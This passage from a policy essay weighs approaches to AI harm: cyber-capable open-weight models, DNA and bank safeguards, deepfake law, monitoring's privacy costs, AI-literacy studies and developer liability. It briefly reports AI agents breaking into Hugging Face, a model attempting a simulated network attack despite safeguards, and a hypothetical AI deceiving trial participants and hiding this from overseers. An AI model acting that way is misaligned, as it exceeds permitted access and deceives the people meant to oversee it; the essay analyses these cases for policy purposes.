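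The half-year gap helps if defenders use it, and AISI itself presents it as time to prepare. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, while a hospital may run old software for years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed ones in 2027, which gives a health ministry a rough deadline for preparing.

Banning open-weight models would sacrifice their benefits and come too late for those already published. Hospitals can run them without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers need access to weights for some safety work. Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Rescorla points out that criminals would easily get hold of existing models despite a ban. Testing a new model before its weights are released is more practical, because the developer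 can still withhold them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, appeared in July, four days before the planned release of the weights. It found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Neither government had a general power to delay the release of a Chinese company's model, so the warning mainly helped defenders.

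### Protecting the target

Rescorla would put much of the effort outside the model, because determined attackers can use open-weight models and because harmful requests often look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor made the second point about phishing emails, and it applies equally to nude images.

For software, Rescorla would start with the systems that run hospitals, power and water, and with widely used free software that no large company maintains. Many of these free projects have tiny budgets, so public money could achieve a lot. AI can help by finding flaws or rewriting old programs in safer programming languages, though people cannot easily review so much new code. Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term, since they have similar tools and can exploit a flaw before the software's owner distributes a fix.

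Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by comparing each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This helps regardless of which AI model a would-be attacker consulted, but it protects the public well only if nearly every supplier does it. In fraud cases, the victim's bank is often the last party able to stop a payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives them a strong reason to question unusual transfers.

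These measures are useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong, because they also stop attackers who use no AI. But bank regulators, health ministries and computer security agencies are responsible for most of the work. A government that judges its effort on misuse by its AI budget alone will miss much of what protects people, and may spend too much on the model because that is the part its AI officials control.

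### What the law requires

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the American law with the most direct effect on AI misuse. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to provide a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

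The 48-hour rule suits the problem because a victim doesn't have to identify the culprit or the software. It applies to an image from an open-weight model just as it does to one from Grok. Its main weakness is that much of the harm may happen before the image is removed, since a picture can spread through a whole school in an afternoon. Civil liberties groups also fear false reports. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but a platform that wrongly keeps one up risks a penalty, so a cautious company will remove nearly everything reported. Congress could reduce wrongful removals by penalising knowingly false requests and letting the person who posted an image appeal its removal.

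Enforcement against individual sites has had mixed results. Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for such images, closed in 2025 after press coverage and the act's passage. Rescorla cites research suggesting that its users moved elsewhere and that total activity did not fall. This is a reason to focus on mainstream platforms, where most people would come across the images, and on the apps that make them. The EU's new ban covers AI systems that generate such images, while the American act covers publishing them.

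Governments have also begun to restrict hacking tools. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, under export controls. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Both measures limit who gets a capability, but neither can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

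### Costs to researchers and to privacy

Defenders need many of the abilities that attackers want. Martin reports that Anthropic announced in December 2026 that no customer could use Claude to try to break encryption. Cryptographers test encryption by trying to break it, so the ban also stops people who would have found a weakness and warned the public. The American order on Mythos likewise shut out foreign hospitals and software companies along with foreign spies.

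Developers can reduce this drawback by giving vetted researchers fuller access. A university laboratory or a large security firm can probably pass, while an independent researcher, who may be just as good at finding flaws, will have more trouble proving a legitimate purpose. An outside body that decided applications within days and allowed appeals would be fairer than letting each developer choose, and would cost little compared with most of the measures in this section.

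Monitoring has a different drawback, because a company must examine conversations that people may think are private. Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 is planning serious harm. A detector that catches 90% of these dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. Investigators would have to read the conversations of roughly eleven innocent people for every dangerous one, and some of those conversations would be about illness, debt or an unhappy marriage.

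Stored conversations can also end up with people other than investigators. A court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. A government looking for dissidents would value such records too, and Anthropic's report describes people trying to use AI for that purpose. Strict monitoring is easier to justify for pathogens and attacks on infrastructure than for every kind of wrongdoing, and developers could quickly delete conversations that raise no such concern. Repairing a hospital's software protects patients without requiring anyone to read conversations.

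## The case for teaching users what AI systems cannot do

More than a billion people now use AI, often directly from the developer, with no hospital, bank or employer to choose the tool or check its answers. Repairing a hospital's software does not help someone at home who asks a chatbot whether a headache needs a doctor. In those cases the user is the last, and sometimes the only, person who can stop a mistake.

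Advocates of teaching users also say that users know things nobody else does. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache knows which symptoms they left out, whether they are about to act on the answer and how much a mistake would harm them, while the developer sees only what the user typed. Good judgement should also carry over between products, since checking a chatbot's quotations is just as useful with next year's model or an open-weight one. Teaching is also cheap, since a two-hour lesson for 25 pupils would cost less than $5 a pupil if the teacher cost $60 an hour.

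There is good evidence that people get poor results from capable models. The evidence that lessons or warnings fix this is more mixed, and researchers have barely tested whether the benefits last.

### Good models, poor results

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

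Participants left out details that the model needed, and when the model mentioned the right condition, they often failed to include it in their answer. They were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully. The models are also old by now. But giving the models more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because they already had nearly all they needed.

The trial supports teaching users, though the most useful lesson would have been that a model cannot take account of a symptom nobody has mentioned in the conversation. It equally supports building chatbots that ask more questions before they answer.

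### What a short course changes

A course can teach people to notice when a question is missing information. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. It covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging whether a prompt would get a good answer. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts lacked information the model needed.

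Untrained pupils accepted 66.7% of the deficient prompts, while trained pupils accepted 51.5%. After accepting one, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. Trained pupils' final answers improved less than their habits did, averaging 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29 for untrained pupils. Attendance depended on class timetables, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test.

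The practice exercises did not involve the science problems, so the pupils had carried a habit over to a new task, at least for two days. However, simply telling people to be sceptical may backfire. When untrained pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were about four points worse than when they accepted one, while trained pupils showed no such drop.

Studies conflict on whether training helps people spot wrong answers. The trained French pupils were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy course did not reduce reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Longer courses don't guarantee that people will spot errors either. The doctors in the study by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still misled them.

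Sycophancy makes some errors especially hard to catch, because users have little reason to suspect advice that repeats what they already believe. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that when users' mistakes entered the model's advice, both the advice and the users' final performance were worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the model less likely to copy their incorrect rankings directly, which improved its advice, but it did not stop the mistakes from spreading. A course cannot tell users which of their beliefs are wrong. Chen and colleagues' work on reducing sycophancy in the model itself depends less on what the user knows.

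Courses should not aim to make people use AI less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, but that how much they relied on it depended mainly on motivation. A student who uses a chatbot daily and checks its output may be at less risk than one who rarely uses it but believes everything it produces.

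### Warnings and displayed doubt

A warning reaches people who would never attend a course, but it can make them distrust good answers along with bad ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from images. They answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. The researchers presented the advice in one of several ways, such as with a disclaimer or with uncertain passages highlighted. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at relying on right advice while rejecting wrong advice.

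Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100 and a user working alone is right 50 times. A user who accepts every answer gets 90 right. If a warning leads them to reject ten answers at random and work those out alone, they get 86 right. If eight of the ten rejected answers were wrong, they would get 93 right. A general warning does more harm when the chatbot is more accurate, because more of the answers users reject are correct.

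An AI system helps users more by expressing doubt about a particular answer than by carrying a permanent label. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI began its answer with the words in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect. Developers therefore have to test the exact wording on real users before relying on it.

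Explanations of AI suggestions are less helpful than they sound. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the others. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists earlier methods that include delaying the AI's advice and asking people to decide for themselves first. These two methods suit a single decision, such as whether a mole looks dangerous, but would soon annoy someone drafting a letter with a chatbot's help. The same paper tested telling writers about values the AI might have, which reduced their reliance on it without interrupting them. That reduction alone does not show that they relied on the AI less where it was wrong.

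Whoever designs the product carries out all the methods in this group. A user can learn what an expression of doubt means but cannot make a chatbot express doubt.

### Limits that change with the model

Models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) looks at the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. The share was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Teaching users that chatbots make up an answer when they lack the right one would therefore be fairly accurate for Astra but inaccurate for Argon.

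How often an AI system guesses can depend on its effort setting as well as its model. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis had reported 11% at high effort in October. Few users would expect a higher effort setting to lead to more guessing.

A low rate of guessing does not make a model the best choice for everyone. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the test's highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or partly answer the other 9%. When it cannot answer correctly, it guesses more than half the time. A cautious model that could answer only 30% of the questions correctly and guessed on 4% of the rest would give about three wrong answers in 100 questions but leave 67 unanswered. Someone with a good library nearby might prefer the cautious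 model, while someone who needs a rough answer quickly might not.

Knowledge of what AI systems cannot do also dates quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro guessed 88% of the time on the first version of the test, the same rate as Google's previous models. About a year later, two of Google's models were the least likely to guess. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. A pupil who learned in 2025 that Google's models often guess would have had the wrong idea by the following autumn.

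Developers' own figures are no easier to use. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis measure hallucination differently, so a careful reader could find a "hallucination rate" of 2% for one version of Astra and 59% for a slightly later one, and both could be correct.

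*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on a standard test would mean to an everyday user, and suggests plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave. These would help if somebody rewrote them for every release. Schools cannot revise their lessons that often, so they would do better to teach what stays true whatever a model's error rate, such as that fluent writing is no evidence of accuracy, and that an answer needs a second source if acting on it could do serious harm. The lasting lesson about agents is to give them access only to accounts in which the user could tolerate a mistake.

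### What Article 4 asks of employers

The European Union is the first jurisdiction to impose a general legal duty on organisations to promote AI literacy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. The duty, in Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. At first, they had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

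The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI Act's literacy requirement in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new wording, shows that organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They must still consider what their staff already know, the setting in which AI is used and the people it is used on. But the amended Act adds that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

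Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, interprets the AI literacy duty in Article 4 loosely. Its *AI literacy* page tells organisations that they need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, but an inspector would have trouble faulting a firm that ran any relevant training. The Bundesnetzagentur's page also advises organisations to keep records of their training, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. That risk gives employers a better reason to train people properly than the text of Article 4 does.

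Article 4 also leaves out most of the people who motivate the case for teaching users. It requires organisations to teach only those who work for them. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons, but nobody has to teach patients or rejected borrowers anything, and people who use chatbots at home have no employer to teach them.

Schools and public courses can reach users. Interface reports that Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory AI lessons, and that Finland's free online course, Elements of AI, has had more than two million enrolments worldwide. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 with help from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Giving each of those workers two hours of lessons would take 20 million hours. If an hour of their time is worth £20, that would cost £400 million, about 15 times the Alignment Project's funding. Employers would bear most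 of the cost in lost working time, so little of it would appear in the government's budget.

Nobody yet knows what this spending achieves. Interface found "no published evidence" that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. It recommends that governments develop a reliable way to measure literacy before they certify courses, because certifying too early could become a box-ticking exercise. The measure should record what people do, because in the French trial, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not predict how well they used the chatbot or how they scored. A ministry that judged its courses by asking people whether they felt more confident might therefore fund the wrong ones.

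### When the user could have checked

The main objection to teaching users what AI systems cannot do is that it shifts blame to the people with the least control. Google tried to do this in a Munich court in a case about its AI Overviews, the model-written summaries shown above search results. For some searches, the overview associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps after mistaking them for unrelated businesses. Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly.

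In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the court rejected this defence and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the court treated the summary as Google's own statement. The summary was complete in itself and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable, so they had no reason to check it. The ruling is provisional, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). British Columbia's tribunal had reasoned in much the same way about Air Canada's chatbot.

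Checking would also have been harder than Google suggested, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the scams. This problem is common. In an analysis of AI Overviews by the start-up Oumi, the summaries were right 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A user who followed the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer.

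Even when checking works, it is a wasteful way to correct a widely read mistake. If 100,000 people see a false summary and each spends two minutes checking it, they spend more than 3,300 hours in total. Google could compare the summary with its sources once, as the court pointed out. Understanding AI also does little to protect the person a summary describes, who depends on readers to doubt it. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing after Google's summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

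In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that a company should answer for an AI's words as it would for an employee's. If companies were excused for their AI's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace careful writers with error-prone software. This argument is persuasive for statements a company publishes, as in Google's case, but less so for a private conversation in which the user supplied half the facts, as Bean's participants did.

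Supporters of AI literacy reply that it can add to other people's duties without replacing them. Article 4, for example, requires the employer to arrange the training and gives the worker no new legal duty. The Bundesnetzagentur's warning about the duty of care goes further, because it means poor training could be grounds for holding the employer responsible. A user who understands AI is also more likely to recognise a fault, complain and keep a screenshot as proof.

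The reply is sound as long as courts do not treat a warning as a defence, and the Munich judgment leaves some doubt about that. The court relied partly on the fact that nothing indicated the summary might be wrong, so TCI Law suggests a prominent disclaimer at the top. Google's summaries now end with a small grey note that they may include mistakes, but TCI Law doubts this is enough. If a larger note did shift responsibility, Google could protect itself by adding a line of text, while the publishers would suffer nearly the same harm. The court thought Google's commercial interests would limit this tactic, because a summary that everyone knew to be unreliable would be much less useful.

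Legislators could make clear that a general warning never excuses a false statement about somebody else. Specific warnings deserve more weight when the user alone controls what happens next. For example, a user who is clearly told that an agent can make payments without asking, and then gives it access to a bank account, has made a choice that neither the developer nor anyone else could make for them.

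## The case for making developers pay for harm

Some people would govern most of AI by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. A legislature can, for example, decide who pays for a false statement and leave the company to work out how to avoid making one. Each developer would buy whatever mix of precautions reduced that harm most cheaply, so officials would not have to choose between alignment research, safeguards against misuse and checks on customers.

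Weil (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers take too little care because the risks of training and releasing a powerful model fall mostly on other people. A tax suits carbon dioxide because governments can estimate the damage each tonne does but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks payment after the harm suits AI better, because nobody can measure how much risk a training decision adds, but people can often trace a harm to a particular system and the companies behind it.

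### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

Suppose 1,000 small firms use an AI agent to make bookings. It sometimes cancels strangers' reservations, which costs those strangers £2 million a year. The developer could prevent 80% of this harm, worth £1.6 million, by retraining the model for £300,000 a year. The firms could prevent just as much by having staff approve every cancellation, at £1,000 a firm, or £1 million in total. The strangers can do almost nothing to prevent the harm, so the developer is the least-cost avoider.

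If the strangers can claim from the developer, it will retrain the model. If they can claim only from the firms, each firm will expect about £2,000 a year in claims and will spend £1,000 to avoid £1,600 of that. Society then pays £700,000 more than retraining would cost, for the same protection. The firms could pay for the retraining together, at £300 each, but somebody would have to organise them, and each firm would do better if the others paid. Making the developer liable also leaves it free to change its method. If its engineers found a £100,000 filter that worked equally well, it could switch without asking a regulator.

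The least-cost avoider is not always the developer. Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot's account of the refund policy far more cheaply than any developer could. According to an article in Lawfare, users' responsibility should grow with their ability to judge the risk, partly because an imperfect tool can still be valuable to people who understand it. Calabresi's principle therefore supports making developers pay for faults in the model, such as a tendency to get around restrictions, but not for every harm to which a model contributed.

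### Paying for carelessness or for all harm

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A developer that refused to spend £300,000 on retraining a model to prevent £1.6 million of harm would fail that test. If it did retrain the model, strangers harmed by the model would bear the remaining £400,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay that too, however careful it had been.

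The difference matters most for precautions that nobody has invented yet. Suppose research costing £150,000 a year would halve the remaining harm, saving £200,000. A strictly liable developer has a reason to pay for the research, but one facing only negligence claims does not, because no court is likely to call a developer careless for failing to use a method that does not exist. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field.

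Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose the booking agent earns its developer £350,000 a year after the retraining. If the developer had to pay for the remaining £400,000 of harm, it would lose money and might withdraw the product. Withdrawal would be the right result unless the agent also saved restaurants, say, £1 million a year in missed bookings, because people would then be worse off overall without it.

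Weil would rather subsidise such benefits directly than let developers impose risks on strangers. Subsidies are fairer to the strangers, but the government would have to identify the benefits and decide what they were worth, and liability was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

### Bessent's refusal and the law behind it

The United States government has adopted part of this view. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration would not give AI companies a "liability shield". According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent objected to laboratories warning of possible extinction while asking the government to take over their liability. He said that humans, not AI, are responsible for the risks, and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents. He added that the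 laboratories "can slow down any time they want to".

Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But refusing to exempt a company from liability puts pressure on it only if victims could win under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Rossini (2026) likewise found in December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, that essential gaps remain, especially for developers.

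Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would probably fail under such a rule. However, AB 316 does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the victim was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A developer whose agent did something unexpected can therefore make much the same argument as the barred one by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable.

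*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is one of two lawsuits that have tested whether existing law can hold companies upstream of the deployer liable. A mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

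In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday after employers using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, but under them a developer that supplies one product to thousands of employers could face claims from all of their applicants.

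Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, and the industry is still working out what counts as careful. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. If he is right, Bessent's policy will encourage developers to adopt known precautions but do little to make them look for new ones.

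Companies that use agents already face the threat of claims. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises them to build controls into agents now instead of waiting for a dispute. This advice fits Weil's argument that companies respond to the liability they expect as well as to damages they have paid.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed to clarify who is liable. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the congressional proposals, the draft is therefore the closest to what Weil wants, and it would help people like the gym customer in Melbourne, who had no contract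 with anyone involved.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would still require fault but would allow harsher punishment. Developers would be liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill also covers operators of agents and includes criminal liability, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A prison sentence can deter an executive whose company could easily afford the damages. But courts would have to decide which limits are "reasonable", and defenders want many of the same hacking abilities.

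An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, lists four grounds for a claim: careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular development steps, so companies can choose their own. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

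That arrangement suits a family doctor who bought a faulty notes tool, but would be less suitable for a large hospital that ignored obvious errors. Under Calabresi's test, the hospital should pay for harm it could have prevented more cheaply than the developer could.

Other senators would combine liability with direct regulation. A discussion draft from March 2026 would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, negotiators discussed a similar duty alongside a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. If those included AB 316, the draft could revive the defence that the AI acted by itself, even though it is meant to make developers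 more responsible.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to much of the AI that people buy. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's representative can be liable instead. A contract with the victim cannot exclude this liability.

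The directive also makes proof easier for claimants. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively hard to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may rebut this presumption. However, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that even experts do not fully understand may rely heavily on this defence.

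Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. A patient injured because a notes tool recorded the wrong drug could have a claim. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's overpriced ticket, a missed gym class, a discriminatory job rejection, or a company's losses from a break-in. National laws may still cover some of these cases, though they usually require proof of fault.

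The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

The withdrawal divided the European Parliament in October 2026. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger and asked for an act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied for the centre-right that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

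Kokalari does not answer part of the complaint. Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the person or business harmed. The gap is widest for harm caused during tests, because the new product rules apply only once a product is on the market or in service. Some of Kokalari's colleagues seem to agree. A policy researcher interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) listed Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

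### Proving the cause

A victim must usually prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, calls this an impossible burden when the developer holds the evidence about design and training. It has drafted a model law imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm.

Courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened. Anat Lior, an assistant law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to AI models. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, a victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims in the clearest cases of misalignment without making developers pay for every accident.

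Causation remains a problem even under strict liability. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that courts can handle it with the methods they already use for medical malpractice, where nobody can be certain that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. That comparison works well for one doctor, one tool and one patient, but less well when an agent from one company hires an agent from a second, which uses a third company's software.

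Srinivasan, writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog, points out that no human may have chosen that combination, and that AB 316 does not settle how the companies should share the blame. She would require a log of each handoff between agents, recording the instructions, the output and the developer. Without those logs, each company could blame the others, and the victim could not show which was right.

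Developers can also use contracts to shift the cost of harm to others. The institute complains that they push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. Someone outside the contract can still sue the developer, but the contract can require the smaller company to cover the developer's losses. The developer, which is best placed to prevent the harm, then has little reason to do so. Colorado's new law voids some terms that shift liability for discrimination, and other legislatures could do the same for physical or financial harm.

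Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that searches its records for dangerous behaviour may find evidence that helps its opponents in court. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like its models' break-ins and published what it found, but a company facing a lawsuit over each discovery might prefer not to search. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability must be combined with regulation, with officials or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate. Governments would then have to require at least one method, testing, which undermines the claim that they can leave the choice of method to developers.

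### When the damage exceeds the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average. But the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million on average, and it would be better off financially without the safeguard. An article in Noema makes the general point that a company has no financial reason to care how far damages exceed its assets.

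The problem is smaller for richer developers. A company worth $1 trillion would save the full $5 billion by adopting the same safeguard. Liability may therefore deter the richest developers fairly well but fail to deter a start-up with equally dangerous technology.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses, while they can still pay. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

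American law presents large obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil says would be hard to prove in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could change that requirement, but constitutional limits are harder to avoid. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone at risk in Weil's imagined catastrophe.

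The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. If the jury in the example chose 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and if it chose 2%, they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury at least has the benefit of seeing how the system failed. That is true, but the jury may also exaggerate the danger because something did go wrong. A developer that expected verdicts to vary widely would have trouble deciding how much to spend on safety.

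Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never generate the smaller lawsuits that were supposed to make its developer careful.

### Making developers insure

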